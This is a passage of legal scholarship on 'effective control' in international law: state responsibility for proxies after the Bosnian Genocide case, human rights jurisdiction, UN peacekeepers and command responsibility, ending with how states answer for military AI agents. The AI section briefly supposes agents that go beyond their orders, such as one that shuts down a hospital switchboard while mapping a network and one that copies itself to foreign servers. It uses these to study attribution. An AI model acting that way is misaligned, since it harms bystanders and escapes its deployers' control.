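Srebrenica was a Muslim enclave and a United Nations safe area, where a Dutch battalion was stationed. The Bosnian Serb army attacked on 6 July 1995 and took the town on 11 July. Its forces separated the men from their families and killed more than 7,000 of the men, mainly between 13 and 16 July. The International Court of Justice accepted that the intention to destroy the group was established only from about 12 or 13 July, after the town fell.

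The court first considered whether the killers were organs of Yugoslavia. Bosnia pointed out that Belgrade authorities paid some of the Bosnian Serb officers and had handled the promotion of their commander, General Ratko Mladić. The court held that a salary does not make someone an organ. The president of the Bosnian Serb republic had appointed these officers, and they exercised that republic's authority.

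The court also rejected the argument from complete dependence. It accepted that the Bosnian Serbs could not have carried out their most significant military activities without Yugoslav support. But their leaders had disagreed with Belgrade over strategy, and the judges took this as evidence of a limited but real margin of independence.

The court reached a similar result on the Scorpions, a paramilitary unit filmed executing six Bosnian Muslims at Trnovo. Two intercepted messages described the unit as part of Serbia's interior ministry. Neither message was addressed to Belgrade, and Serbia said the senders were Bosnian Serb police officials. The court was not persuaded that the Scorpions were a Serbian organ in mid-1995.

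The remaining basis for attribution was instructions, direction or control under Article 8. Bosnia argued that genocide consists of many separate acts, so the court should ask whether Yugoslavia controlled the campaign as a whole. The judges rejected this argument and required instructions or effective control "in respect of each operation". They also held that the rules of attribution do not change with the gravity of the wrong unless there is a clearly expressed special rule.

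The evidence on the killings favoured Serbia. A 2002 report by the Netherlands Institute for War Documentation concluded that Belgrade had known of the planned attack, and noted that two Western intelligence services believed the July operations were coordinated with Belgrade. But the institute found no evidence that Yugoslav soldiers or security agents helped to prepare the executions. A CIA study found signs that Yugoslav or Serbian units may have joined the battle, but no similar evidence that they were involved in the massacres. The court concluded that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided to kill the men, without Yugoslavia's instructions or effective control.

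These findings leave some doubt about where an operation begins and ends. Evidence of coordination with Belgrade would at least have been relevant to control if the operation was the capture of the enclave and everything that followed, but it proved very little if the operation was the killing of the prisoners. The court put most weight on the evidence about the killings, but it did not give a general rule for drawing the boundary.

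### Why the court found overall control too broad

The International Court of Justice gave great weight to the tribunal's findings about events in Bosnia and who was criminally liable, but much less to its views on state responsibility. The tribunal had jurisdiction only over individuals, and it could have decided Tadić's case without settling when a state is responsible.

The court also said that the degree of state involvement needed for a war to count as international can differ from the degree needed to make the state responsible for a particular act in that war. It said that overall control "may well" be suitable for classifying wars, but declined to decide the point.

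The court's main objection rested on the principle that a state is responsible only for its own conduct, meaning the conduct of people who act on its behalf. The court said overall control "stretches too far, almost to breaking point" the connection between the conduct of a state's organs and its responsibility. Under that test, a government that helped to plan a summer campaign would be responsible for a massacre that its officials neither ordered nor knew about.

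Supporters of Tadić can reply that a government is already responsible for massacres that its own soldiers commit without its orders. The court's position depends on treating an army as part of the state but a sponsored militia as separate, unless the militia is completely dependent on the state. This distinction is coherent and fits the limited scope of Article 7. The court's reasoning on state practice is weaker, because it declared that its own test reflected customary law without discussing the decisions that the tribunal had cited against that test.

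The court also said that a state is responsible under Article 8 because its own organs caused the wrongful conduct, by giving instructions or exercising control. Eatwell points out that this is hard to reconcile with the official commentary, under which conduct stays attributable even if a group under effective control ignored particular instructions. If the state's control must cause the act, a group that disobeys is arguably outside effective control when it does so.

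### Cassese's defence of Tadić

Antonio Cassese, one of the judges in the Tadić appeal, answered the court within months in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* (2007). He argued that effective control is inconsistent with a basic principle of state responsibility. According to Eatwell's summary, he also objected that the test's burden of proof can be impossible to meet in practice. He relied on essentially the same decisions that the tribunal had assembled, so his evidence has the weaknesses already described.

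Cassese's point about proof is more persuasive. Officials who want a militia to commit crimes are unlikely to write the order down, and the militia's leaders have their own reasons to keep quiet. Srebrenica is not the best example, though, because the court thought the available evidence suggested that Belgrade had not directed the killings, not just that proof was lacking.

Events in Afrin, in northern Syria, show the problem more clearly. After Turkey and the Syrian fighters it supported claimed control of the city in 2018, members of the armed group allegedly looted homes and shops. A Turkish presidential spokesperson promised an investigation and said some groups had probably not followed orders. Eatwell notes that this disobedience would be irrelevant if the fighters were an organ of the Turkish state. If they were only acting for Turkey under Article 8, looting after a successful operation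 would be peripheral to that operation and would fall outside effective control. The overall control test would probably attribute the looting to Turkey, because Eatwell describes joint operations in which the fighters belonged to the Turkish command structure.

Two judges in the Bosnian Genocide case, Vice-President Awn Al-Khasawneh and Judge Ahmed Mahiou, favoured a compromise. They criticised the majority for not considering whether effective control was the right test when a state and an armed group share the aim of committing international crimes. Al-Khasawneh thought overall control was the better test in such cases.

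Eatwell doubts that this would help. To prove a shared unlawful purpose, a claimant would have to show that the state supplied the group deliberately so that it would commit the crime. That is close to proving specific intent, which may be as hard as proving who ran the operation.

### Eatwell's alternative

Eatwell accepts effective control as the rule for attribution and proposes to fill the gap with a rule on complicity. The act would still be the armed group's own, but the state would be responsible for helping. Her proposal builds on existing duties in humanitarian and human rights law that forbid states to encourage or facilitate certain acts. The present Articles contain only part of such a rule, because Article 16 makes a state responsible for knowingly assisting another state's wrongful act but does not cover help to an armed group.

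The Bosnian Genocide case shows the appeal and limits of this idea. The Genocide Convention already prohibits complicity, so the International Court of Justice could consider it even after finding that the genocide was not attributable to Serbia. The court had little doubt that the killers had used resources supplied under Yugoslavia's general policy of aid. But Bosnia also had to prove that the authorities in Belgrade were clearly aware, when they supplied the aid, that genocide was about to take place or was under way. The court was not satisfied that anyone had told them of the decision to commit genocide, which the killers made shortly before they began to carry it out. It did find that Serbia had breached its separate duty to prevent genocide.

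Under complicity, the parties would therefore dispute what the state knew instead of what it controlled. For a state that keeps supplying a group with a long record of atrocities, knowledge should often be easier to prove than command of a particular raid. Knowledge would be much harder to prove for a sudden crime like the one at Srebrenica. Complicity still describes the sponsor's role more accurately than overall control does, because it holds the state responsible for the help it gave.

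### Where the two tests stand in 2026

The International Court of Justice applies effective control to state responsibility, and its July 2025 climate opinion did not loosen the test. The ICTY, which created the overall control test, closed at the end of 2017, but the International Criminal Court had already adopted that test for classifying wars in its 2012 judgment against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. Judges can use both tests without contradiction if they apply effective control only to state responsibility and overall control only to classifying wars. The unresolved dispute is over the wider claim in Tadić that overall control also makes a state responsible.

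One way to revive that claim is to treat overall control as a special rule for a particular field. Article 55 allows such rules, but Milanovic (2020), in *Special Rules of Attribution of Conduct in International Law*, surveyed the law of war, the use of force and European human rights law and found that they were rare and always controversial. If a special rule has to be "clearly expressed", as the court requires, he thinks there may be none at all. He also finds it hard to justify one rule of attribution for terrorism and another for genocide. He sees the growth of complicity doctrines in particular fields as the best reason for variation, but most of these would not be rules of attribution. This gives some support to Eatwell's approach.

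Anyone who wants a looser test for cyber operations, where a government can support hackers from a distance without directing any particular intrusion, faces the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues treat it as disputed whether any special rule exists for such operations. Overall control might also help less than its supporters expect, because the tribunal reserved it for organised groups with a military structure. A loose network of hackers would fall under the stricter rule, which requires specific instructions or later approval.

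In November 2026, scholars were debating whether state responsibility can still provide meaningful accountability. *Heterogeneous Non-State Actors, Incoherent Causal Inquiries and Vague Obligations* (Friškovec, 2026) closed a symposium on that question. The contributors, some optimistic and others sceptical, examined vague obligations, the unclear role of causation, and the law's failure to address non-state actors. Their concern with non-state actors overlaps with Cassese's, but such a debate cannot change the test that the International Court of Justice applies.

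### One assault under both tests

In Eatwell's example, a state sends an armed group against an enemy stronghold, and the group uses chemical weapons or executes prisoners on its own initiative. With a few details added, the example shows how the two tests differ.

State A pays and arms a militia in neighbouring State B. The militia has its own commander, raises some of its own money and has rejected A's advice before. Officers from A help plan its summer campaign and tell the militia to capture a hilltop fort by lawful means. The officers then stay in A while the commander chooses the day and runs the assault. The militia fires chlorine shells at the fort and shoots the prisoners after the garrison surrenders.

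Under the International Court of Justice's approach, the militia is not completely dependent on A, and A's officers did not control the assault. Shooting prisoners clearly went beyond the instruction A gave. The chlorine is less clear, because B could argue that the shells were incidental to the mission of taking the fort, although Eatwell reads the official commentary as excluding responsibility for both crimes.

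Under Tadić, both crimes are attributable to A because the militia is an organised group and A financed it, armed it and helped to plan its campaign. The instruction to fight lawfully does not change this, because a state with overall control is responsible for the group's acts even when the group disobeys its instructions.

Small changes to the facts can bring the tests back together:

| Facts | Effective control | Overall control |
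|---|---|---|
| As described | Shootings not attributable; chlorine arguable | Both crimes attributable |
| A's officers direct the assault throughout, including the handling of prisoners | Both crimes attributable | Both crimes attributable |
| A supplies only money and weapons, with no planning and no instructions | Neither crime attributable | Neither crime attributable |
| The attackers are a loose band without a commander, and A neither orders nor approves the crimes | Shootings not attributable; chlorine arguable | Test does not apply; Tadić requires specific instructions or later approval, subject to its exception for entrusted tasks |

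On the original facts, both tests could apply at once. A criminal court could use A's overall control to classify the war as international and convict the militia's commander of a grave breach for shooting the prisoners. The International Court of Justice could then hold that the same shootings were not acts of State A.

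## What else does "effective control" mean in international law?

Courts also use "effective control" for tests that have nothing to do with proxies. In human rights law, a state that effectively controls territory abroad must respect the rights of the people who live there. When a government lends soldiers to the United Nations, whichever of the two has effective control over the soldiers' conduct is responsible for it. In international criminal law, commanders have effective control over subordinates whose crimes they can prevent or punish.

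A ruling from one of these fields can be a poor guide to the others. *Control in International Law* (Rikhof and Cocan, 2019) compares control across human rights law, occupation, statehood and state responsibility, but leaves out criminal law because control has a very different purpose there. The fields also differ on whether an unused power to control counts. It was not enough in Nicaragua's case against the United States, but it can be in some other fields.

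### Control of territory

The European Convention on Human Rights requires its member states to secure certain rights to everyone within their jurisdiction. If a victim was outside a state's jurisdiction, the state had no obligations to that person under the Convention, so the European Court of Human Rights does not need to decide whose act caused the harm. A state's jurisdiction is normally limited to its own territory, but effective control of foreign territory is one of the exceptions.

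The exception comes from Loizidou v. Turkey. Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot, could not reach her land in northern Cyprus because Turkish troops occupied the area. Turkey blamed the local Turkish Cypriot administration, which it regarded as independent. In 1995 the court held that a state takes on Convention duties when military action, lawful or unlawful, gives it "effective control of an area outside its national territory". The duties are the same whether the state controls the area through its own army or through a subordinate local administration.

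In its 1996 judgment, which the Yugoslavia tribunal later relied on in Tadić, the court did not need to decide whether Turkey controlled the administration's policies in detail. A state can therefore have effective control of territory without taking part in a particular local decision, though that would not be enough to establish control of a proxy's operation.

The European Court of Human Rights looks mainly at the strength of a state's military presence when deciding whether the state has effective control, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Why the Strasbourg court upheld a case against the UK*. The applicants in *Al-Skeini and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2011) objected to a test based on troop numbers alone because it would help states evade responsibility. They also argued that it would be perverse to require complete control, since the facts that showed a violation would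 then also be evidence that the state lacked control. Any rule that makes a duty depend on control has this weakness, because neglect can look like a lack of control.

A state that controls an area must secure the whole range of Convention rights there. This includes protecting people from private criminals, so the state can be in breach even if the crime is not attributable to it. The International Court of Justice used similar reasoning in its 1971 opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia, which Rikhof and Cocan quote. South Africa no longer had legal title to administer Namibia, but it was still liable towards other states because it physically controlled the territory.

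### Control of a person

A state can also bring an individual within its jurisdiction without holding any territory, most clearly by taking them into custody. It is harder to say when a state has jurisdiction over people its forces shoot or bomb without detaining them first.

In Banković (2001), the European court refused to hear a complaint about a NATO air strike in Yugoslavia. It later explained that the Convention does not recognise a "cause and effect" notion of jurisdiction. The effect of a bomb on people does not in itself place them under the authority of the state that dropped it.

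Al-Skeini concerned six Iraqis who died in 2003, when Britain was occupying south-east Iraq. Britain accepted that it had jurisdiction over the one who died in a British military prison. It denied jurisdiction over the other five, arguing that a shooting in a ground operation was not really different from a bombing. Its lawyers also accepted the odd consequence that a prisoner in a British army vehicle would come under British jurisdiction only when the vehicle entered the detention facility.

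The European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had jurisdiction over all six. Britain had taken on responsibility for security in the region and some of the powers of a government, so its soldiers exercised authority and control over the people who died in their security operations. In Jaloud (2014), the court reached a similar result for a checkpoint under Dutch command in Iraq, even though the Netherlands was not an occupying power.

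Control over a person creates narrower duties than control over territory. The state must secure only the rights relevant to that person's situation, so a state whose soldiers control someone at a checkpoint does not have to provide schools.

### The 2025 judgment against Russia

Neither control over territory nor control over individuals fitted open warfare well. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had no jurisdiction over its military operations during its five-day war with Georgia in August 2008. The court reasoned that when enemy armies are fighting for territory "in a context of chaos", neither controls the area or the individuals in it.

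The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) covers Russian conduct from 11 May 2014 to 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges readily found that Russia had effective control of the land its troops held after the full-scale invasion of February 2022, for as long as they held it, even where Ukraine later recaptured it. Some 190,000 troops had reportedly gathered at the border before the invasion, and the Russian defence ministry openly acknowledged its gains.

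Shelling and missile strikes were a harder case, because Russia did not control many of the places it attacked. The judges found that Russia had planned these attacks over years to take and keep Ukrainian territory, which was "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos". They held that by carrying out this plan, Russia had assumed a degree of responsibility for the people its attacks affected and had exercised authority and control over them, although it did not have effective control of the area.

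The court's reasoning is narrower than some commentary suggests. JURIST's *Dismantling the Chaos Exception* (2025) describes the ruling as removing barriers that had shielded battlefield conduct from scrutiny, and Strasbourg Observers (2025) calls it a watershed. But the court distinguished the Georgian case without overruling it, and it relied on eight years of coordinated attacks with a territorial aim. A state that fires one missile across a border without trying to hold territory could still rely on Banković.

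The judges treated attribution as a separate step. Russian soldiers were plainly state organs. The status of the armed separatists in Donetsk and Luhansk needed more explanation, because the court had attributed their acts to Russia in an earlier decision in the same case without clearly stating which rule it applied. The Human Rights Law Centre, an intervener, asked the court to clarify that the separatists were de facto organs under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility.

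The European Court of Human Rights did so, finding that the separatists had been completely dependent on Russia's military, political and economic support and were "a mere instrument" of the Russian state. Claimants rarely prove complete dependence, but the evidence here was stronger than Nicaragua's. The court found that Russia had "wholly devised" the separatists' strategy and tactics, which Nicaragua had failed to prove about the United States and the contras. It also found that senior members of the Russian military had held command positions in the separatist forces from the start.

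Russia had also supplied the missile launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 in 2014. The court held Russia responsible both for the launch and for failing to take steps to reduce the danger that the launcher posed to civilian aircraft. A state with jurisdiction must protect people as well as refrain from harming them, and the second finding rests on the duty to protect.

### Soldiers on loan to the United Nations

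UN peacekeepers serve under a UN commander but remain soldiers of their own country, which keeps the power to discipline and prosecute them. If they wrong someone, either the UN or the government that sent them may be responsible.

Article 7 of the International Law Commission's (2011) Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations, a companion to its 2001 Articles on state responsibility, applies when a state places one of its organs at an organisation's disposal. The organ's conduct counts as the organisation's act if the organisation "exercises effective control over that conduct". Article 7 does not cover soldiers whom a state has fully seconded, because their conduct is attributable only to the organisation that receives them.

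According to the Commission's commentary, this test determines which of two bodies a crime by lent troops is attributable to, whereas the test for proxies determines whether a militia's crime is attributable to a state at all. A lower threshold is easier to justify for lent troops because it does not turn a private act into a public one.

Control under Article 7 is a question of fact, whatever the official chain of command. The UN has tended to claim exclusive command of its forces, and its model agreement with contributing states makes it liable to third parties. But the International Law Commission points out that such an agreement binds only the UN and the contributing state, so it cannot take away a victim's rights against whichever of them is responsible. In Somalia in the 1990s, several national contingents sought orders from home before carrying out those of the UN force commander,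 and the Commission thought it would be difficult to attribute their conduct to the UN. A Brussels court similarly held that the commander of the Belgian contingent in Rwanda acted under Belgian authority when he decided to abandon a camp of refugees in Kigali in April 1994.

The European Court of Human Rights used a much looser test in Behrami and Saramati (2007). One complaint concerned two boys in Kosovo, one of whom died when an unexploded cluster bomb went off. The other came from a man whom the NATO-led force had detained. The court asked whether the UN Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" and had delegated only operational command. It found that the Council had, so it attributed the conduct to the UN and declared the complaints inadmissible.

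The Commission replied that operational control matters more, because ultimate control "hardly implies a role in the act in question". The UN Secretary-General also distanced himself from the decision in 2008, saying that the UN would be responsible only as far as its effective operational control extended. The criticism seems right, because the Security Council had authorised an international force in Kosovo but had not decided to detain anyone.

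Al-Jedda (2011) had the opposite outcome. British troops in Iraq, part of a multinational force authorised by the Security Council, had interned Hilal Al-Jedda at a facility in Basra that only British forces controlled. The House of Lords held in 2007 that nobody could realistically say the UN had effective command and control of these troops. The European court agreed that the detention was Britain's act. It found that the Security Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority and control, so it did not have to choose between the two tests.

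### Nuhanović and the power to prevent

Two days before the European court's judgment in Al-Jedda, a Dutch court held that the UN and a government could both have effective control of the same act. The case arose from the fall of Srebrenica on 11 July 1995, when more than 5,000 refugees took shelter in the compound of the Dutch UN battalion, Dutchbat. Hasan Nuhanović, an interpreter for UN observers there, was on a list of local staff who could leave with the battalion, but his parents and his younger brother, Muhamed, were not. The deputy commander, Major Franken, refused to add Muhamed because he had no UN pass.

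By the afternoon of 13 July, Dutch soldiers had found the bodies of murdered men and knew that buses carrying male refugees were not reaching their destination. That evening the family had to leave the compound. Franken told the father, Ibro, that he could stay because he had taken part in talks with General Mladić, but Ibro chose to go with his wife and son, and Bosnian Serb forces killed all three.

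Nuhanović sued the Netherlands. (In another Srebrenica case, a Dutch court had ruled in 2008 that the UN was immune from suit.) The district court dismissed his claim because Dutchbat, the Dutch battalion, had acted as a UN contingent. It would have decided differently only if the Dutch authorities had told the battalion to ignore or disobey UN orders and the battalion had done so.

In 2011, the Court of Appeal in The Hague overturned that judgment (*Gerechtshof 's-Gravenhage, 05-07-2011, BR5388*). It asked whether the state or the UN had given a specific instruction and, if neither had, whether either had "the power to prevent the conduct concerned". It held that more than one party could have effective control of the same conduct, so it examined only the Dutch government's control and left open whether the UN had effective control too.

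The Dutch government could discipline its soldiers and withdraw them from the mission, as any contributing state can. It had also started to intervene directly. On the evening of 11 July, two of the highest-ranking Dutch officers met the UN force commander in Zagreb and agreed on the evacuation. The defence minister, Joris Voorhoeve, instructed that Dutchbat must not cooperate in any separate treatment of the men, and he told its commander by telephone to "save as much as possible". A Dutch general at the UN headquarters in Sarajevo sent Dutchbat guidelines for the withdrawal on behalf of both the UN and the Dutch government, and asked the government whether it found them acceptable. The court concluded that Dutch control was "not only theoretical" but had been exercised in practice.

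It is debatable how much the power to prevent contributed to this result. The court did not find that anyone in The Hague had ordered Franken to send Muhamed away or had known about it. It reasoned that the government could have prevented this if it had known, and that Dutchbat would have obeyed. The government could have controlled that act but did not. However, the court linked the act to the evacuation as a whole, over which the government had exercised control.

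In *Dual Attribution*, Nollkaemper reads the ruling as assessing effective control by whether a state could exercise it. The International Law Commission likewise notes that the court gave the concept a wide meaning. But the court did not have to decide whether a government has effective control if it keeps its power to recall its troops but otherwise does not intervene in the mission. Every contributing state has that power, so if it were enough by itself, almost anything a peacekeeper did on duty would be attributable to the home state.

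The Dutch Supreme Court dismissed the government's appeal on 6 September 2013. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *The Netherlands Supreme Court The Hague, Nuhanovic vs the State* reports that the court approved the test of factual control over the specific conduct. According to Opinio Juris' *Supreme Court Decision Rendered in Dutchbat Case* (2013), the judges applied Article 7 because the Netherlands had kept disciplinary powers and criminal jurisdiction over the troops. They also accepted that international law permits dual attribution, in which the same conduct is attributed to two bodies at once.

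Nuhanović does not loosen the test for proxies. Dutchbat's soldiers were organs of the Dutch state before the Netherlands lent them to the UN, and the Dutch Supreme Court held that they remained so. The contras had no such status, so attributing their conduct to the United States depended much more on control.

### Commanders who could have acted

Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for subordinates' crimes, even if the superior never ordered them. As Rikhof and Cocan summarise the case law, prosecutors must prove that the accused was the perpetrators' superior, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them. Effective control is part of the first requirement and means that the accused had the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes.

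This standard comes from the Čelebići case at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, which concerned a prison camp in central Bosnia where guards killed and tortured Bosnian Serb detainees in 1992. In 1998 the trial judges convicted Zdravko Mucić as the camp's commander, although he argued that nobody had formally appointed him. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated Bosnian forces in the area and had considerable influence, because he had no command over the camp or its guards. Under this approach, which later judgments have followed, real power can be enough even if it is informal, but influence or formal rank alone is not.

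The commander in these cases is guilty because he or she had control and did not use it, unlike a state that controls a proxy's operation. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, requires that the forces be under the commander's effective control and that the crimes result from the commander's "failure to exercise control properly" over them.

The same court requires a more active form of control when prosecutors accuse a leader of committing crimes through an organisation. According to Rikhof and Cocan, the leader must control a hierarchical organisation whose members carry out orders almost automatically. Such a leader is guilty of using the organisation to commit the crimes, whereas a commander under Article 28 is guilty of failing to restrain the troops.

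Jean-Pierre Bemba's case tested how much a commander with effective control must do. Bemba led a Congolese rebel movement, and in 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president defeat a coup attempt. His soldiers murdered, raped and robbed civilians. The trial judges convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years, but in June 2018 the appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two.

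The majority held that the trial judges had been wrong to find that Bemba failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. It did not rule that he lacked effective control. Bemba had set up inquiries and put some soldiers on trial. The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it is for a remote commander to investigate troops in a foreign country. A commander does not have to take every conceivable measure, and judges must consider what was feasible at the time. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction.

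A commander's practical power therefore helps determine both whether the commander had a duty to act and how much that duty required. On the trial judges' findings, Bemba was close enough to his troops to have the duty, but the appeals majority considered that his distance from them affected what a court could reasonably expect him to do.

### Exercised and available control

The table compares these tests with the International Court of Justice's test for proxies. The last column points to command responsibility as the closest match for an AI agent that its deployer can stop but does not steer, because a person can meet that test by having a power they never used.

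| Field | Object of control | Typical evidence | Exercised or available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility for proxies | The operation in which the violation occurred | Officials who start, supervise and end the operation | Exercised |
| Human rights: territory | An area abroad | Number of troops; a dependent local administration | Exercised over the area, but not necessarily over each act |
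| Human rights: persons | An individual | Custody; a checkpoint; force within a wider security role or a planned campaign for territory | Exercised |
| Lent troops | The specific conduct of the troops | Orders, joint decisions and whose instructions the troops follow | Exercised; in Nuhanović, a power to prevent also counted, alongside the government's actual involvement |
| Command responsibility | Subordinates | Real power to give orders, investigate and punish | Available; the offence lies in failing to use it |

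## If a state's own officials deploy the agent, is a control test needed?

A control test is probably not needed. Soldiers, intelligence officers and ministry staff are part of the state, so under Article 4 whatever they do in their official capacity is the state's conduct, whether or not anyone in the central government controlled the particular act. Most scholars who have considered the point apply the same rule when officials use an AI system. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, gives the example of a military unit that uses an autonomous capability in a cyber operation. The operation is attributable to the unit's state even if the unit could not reasonably have anticipated the consequences.

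The main doubt concerns systems so autonomous that no human seems to be acting. For these, Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2023) suggests returning to Article 8 and treating the system itself as acting under the state's direction or control. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2024) replies that the problem does not exist, because a state that deploys a weapon has already acted. Both papers are mainly about weapons, but their arguments apply equally to an AI agent that an army or a spy agency sends into a foreign network.

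### Boutin's four scenarios

Boutin starts from the premise that a state can act only through people. The Articles on State Responsibility refer to organs, persons, groups and entities, and she reads all these terms to mean human beings, alone or together. She also requires that a person's act or omission helped to cause the breach. An operator who formally supervises a machine but cannot really influence it has arguably contributed no conduct that a court could attribute to the state.

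Boutin applies this idea to four kinds of system:

1. **Direct control.** A soldier uses object-recognition software as a visual aid while also watching the scene. The soldier's conduct contributes directly to the outcome, so it supports attribution under Article 4.
2. **Autonomous with an override.** An air defence system in automatic mode identifies incoming threats and fires at them within set limits. The operator can abort an attack but has little time and little idea of what is happening, so Boutin considers the override practically meaningless. She relies instead on the officials who decided to deploy the system and set its limits.
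3. **Decision support.** Software suggests targets and an officer decides whether to attack. The officer's conduct is enough if the officer can genuinely assess the suggestions. If the software works too fast or uses too much data for that, Boutin relies on the officials who adopted it.
4. **Full autonomy.** A future system evolves and behaves beyond human control, perhaps as an independent or even sentient entity. Boutin thinks the link to any human conduct could then be too weak for attribution.

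She suggests that a court could attribute the fully autonomous system's conduct directly to the state, without looking for a human in between. The system itself would be the actor, and Article 8 would apply because the system was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

Boutin has doubts about her own solution because it implies that an AI system is an independent agent with some kind of subjectivity. That supports the claim that such systems could have moral agency or legal personality, which she considers highly debatable. She would rather preserve the role of humans. She concludes that military AI creates no gap in state responsibility, so she and Gaeta disagree about how a state becomes responsible, and only in marginal cases about whether it does.

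Boutin's analysis is most useful where it shifts from operators to decision-makers. An operator with two seconds to veto a strike may have little evidence to give a court. The officials who bought the system, tested it and decided where to use it have much more, and their decisions leave records. She gives the example of deciding to deploy a system without checking that it is reliable, which can contribute directly to violations on the battlefield.

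### Gaeta's reply

Gaeta first argues that Boutin treats the scenarios inconsistently. Boutin finds a sufficient causal link in the decision to use the system in both the air defence case and the decision-support case where the officer cannot really assess the suggestions. Officials also decide to use a fully autonomous system, and Gaeta sees no reason why that decision should not be enough too.

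Boutin gives a partial answer. The officials who activate an air defence system also define what it may shoot at, so their choices shape each engagement, whereas the fully autonomous system she describes has developed beyond any such limits. Gaeta describes a fully autonomous weapon more modestly, as one that works without any possibility of operator intervention. On that description, the two kinds of system look more alike than they do in Boutin's article. Still, somebody chose to field a system that could develop beyond its limits, and that choice looks like a cause of what followed.

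Gaeta's more important argument is that attribution does not depend on causation. Roberto Ago, in his work for the International Law Commission, described attribution as a "normative" operation that has nothing to do with natural causality. The law treats certain people's acts as the state's because of the function those people perform. On this view, a court asks whether the people who launched the system were acting for the state, not whether they caused the breach.

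The Commission's commentary supports Gaeta, although its wording is less absolute than Ago's. The commentary bases attribution on legal criteria rather than "the mere recognition of a link of factual causality". Read literally, "mere" means only that causation is not enough, so it could still be necessary. But Article 4 contains no causal requirement, and Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, also concludes that international responsibility does not rest on causation.

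Much of the dispute depends on how one describes the act. Suppose a soldier fires at a tank and the shell goes astray and hits a house. The soldier's act could be firing the shell or destroying the house. If it is firing the shell, the act is clearly the state's, and the destruction of the house bears on the separate question of whether the state broke a rule. Gaeta takes this approach in criminal law too, arguing that the person who launches an attack with an autonomous weapon carries out the attack, even if the weapon fails and hits civilians. Whether that person is guilty then depends mainly on what they intended or knew.

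Causation may therefore become relevant later, when a court decides whether the state breached an obligation. Gaeta acknowledges in a footnote that a particular obligation may require a causal link between the act and the damage, which a claimant must then prove to establish the breach. Boutin's concern about remote human conduct could still matter at that stage. If an agent copied itself to foreign servers and did harm a year after an army launched it, a court might well hesitate to connect the harm to the launch. But it could accept that the launch was an act of the state and then ask what the relevant obligation required, including whether officials should have shut the agent down in the meantime.

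Moving to Article 8 would also raise the kind of causal question that troubles Boutin. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the International Court of Justice based responsibility under Article 8 on the state's organs having caused the conduct. If human conduct is too remote from what a fully autonomous system does, it is hard to see how the same humans could be directing or controlling the system.

Gaeta worries about the practical effect of doubting attribution. States already disclose little about how they choose targets. If they could also argue that an attack was the unexplained act of software, investigators would face a second "black box" inside the first. She calls the suggestion that such an attack might not be the state's act "a dangerous intellectual exercise". The Articles do not contradict her conclusion, but if they did, this argument about consequences would not settle the point.

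### When the agent goes beyond its orders

The two scholars also disagree about Article 7, under which a state remains responsible when its organs exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Boutin suggests that Article 7 could be relevant if a court regarded an advanced AI system as an autonomous agent. The state would then be responsible even when the system went beyond its instructions. Gaeta calls this incorrect because Article 7 applies only to conduct attributable under Articles 4 to 6, and Boutin places the system under Article 8.

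The wording of Article 7 supports Gaeta's view. Boutin paraphrases the article as covering the conduct of "an organ or agent", but it refers to organs and to persons or entities with governmental authority. Pacholska points out that the word "agent" appears often in the Commission's commentary but nowhere in the Articles. A system covered by Article 8 would be subject to the separate rules for proxies that disobey instructions, under which attribution depends on whether the unauthorised act was incidental to the mission or whether the state effectively controlled the operation.

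Those rules could let the state avoid responsibility. Suppose an army tells an agent to map a foreign telephone network, and the agent shuts down a hospital's switchboard while doing so. If the agent counts as a proxy, the army can argue that the shutdown clearly went beyond the mission and that no officer was steering the agent at the time. If the agent is the army's equipment, neither argument affects attribution. The Article 8 approach would therefore give an advantage to a state that uses a system its officers cannot control.

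Samuli Haataja, in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), avoids the difficulty by applying Article 7 to the official instead of the software. Haataja treats autonomous cyber tools as instruments that people use, even when those people cannot foresee every step. One example is Mayhem, a program that defended its own server while attacking others and often surprised its developers with which security holes it chose to patch. Attribution depends on whether the official who used the tool acted with apparent state authority, not on whether the tool did what the official wanted.

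The older cases on Article 7 concern people who misused their position. In the Caire case, Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French boarding-house owner, took him to their barracks and later killed him. They had no authority to do this, but they wore uniforms and used army premises, so Mexico was responsible. Haataja notes that a cyber operation has no uniforms. The nearest equivalent is the use of servers and communication channels that investigators already associate with a particular state.

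Haataja tests this with a variation on Stuxnet in which an official secretly alters the worm so that it also disrupts an Iranian company that competes with the official's family business. The private motive would normally take the act outside Article 7. But the victim sees only a state's weapon delivered through official channels. Haataja thinks the attack would probably appear official, and that this appearance could be enough to make the state responsible.

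The rule may be even broader in wartime. Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Gaeta reports that some commentators read this as covering even soldiers' private acts, because it is often hard to tell in a war whether a soldier is acting officially. On that reading, the state would still be responsible if an officer used a military AI agent for private purposes during an armed conflict.

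### Could software be an organ or a person?

Gaeta and Haataja don't need a theory of what an AI system is, because they look only at the people who use it. Other writers have asked whether the system itself could fit one of the categories in the Articles.

Pacholska agrees with Gaeta that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is a state organ, which is enough under present law to make the state responsible if the attack is unlawful. But she thinks the result could be unfair to the commander. A weapon might pass its legal review, be used in conditions much like those it was tested in, and still malfunction. If the state's responsibility depended on the commander's wrongful conduct, she argues, the commander would have to face disciplinary or even criminal charges.

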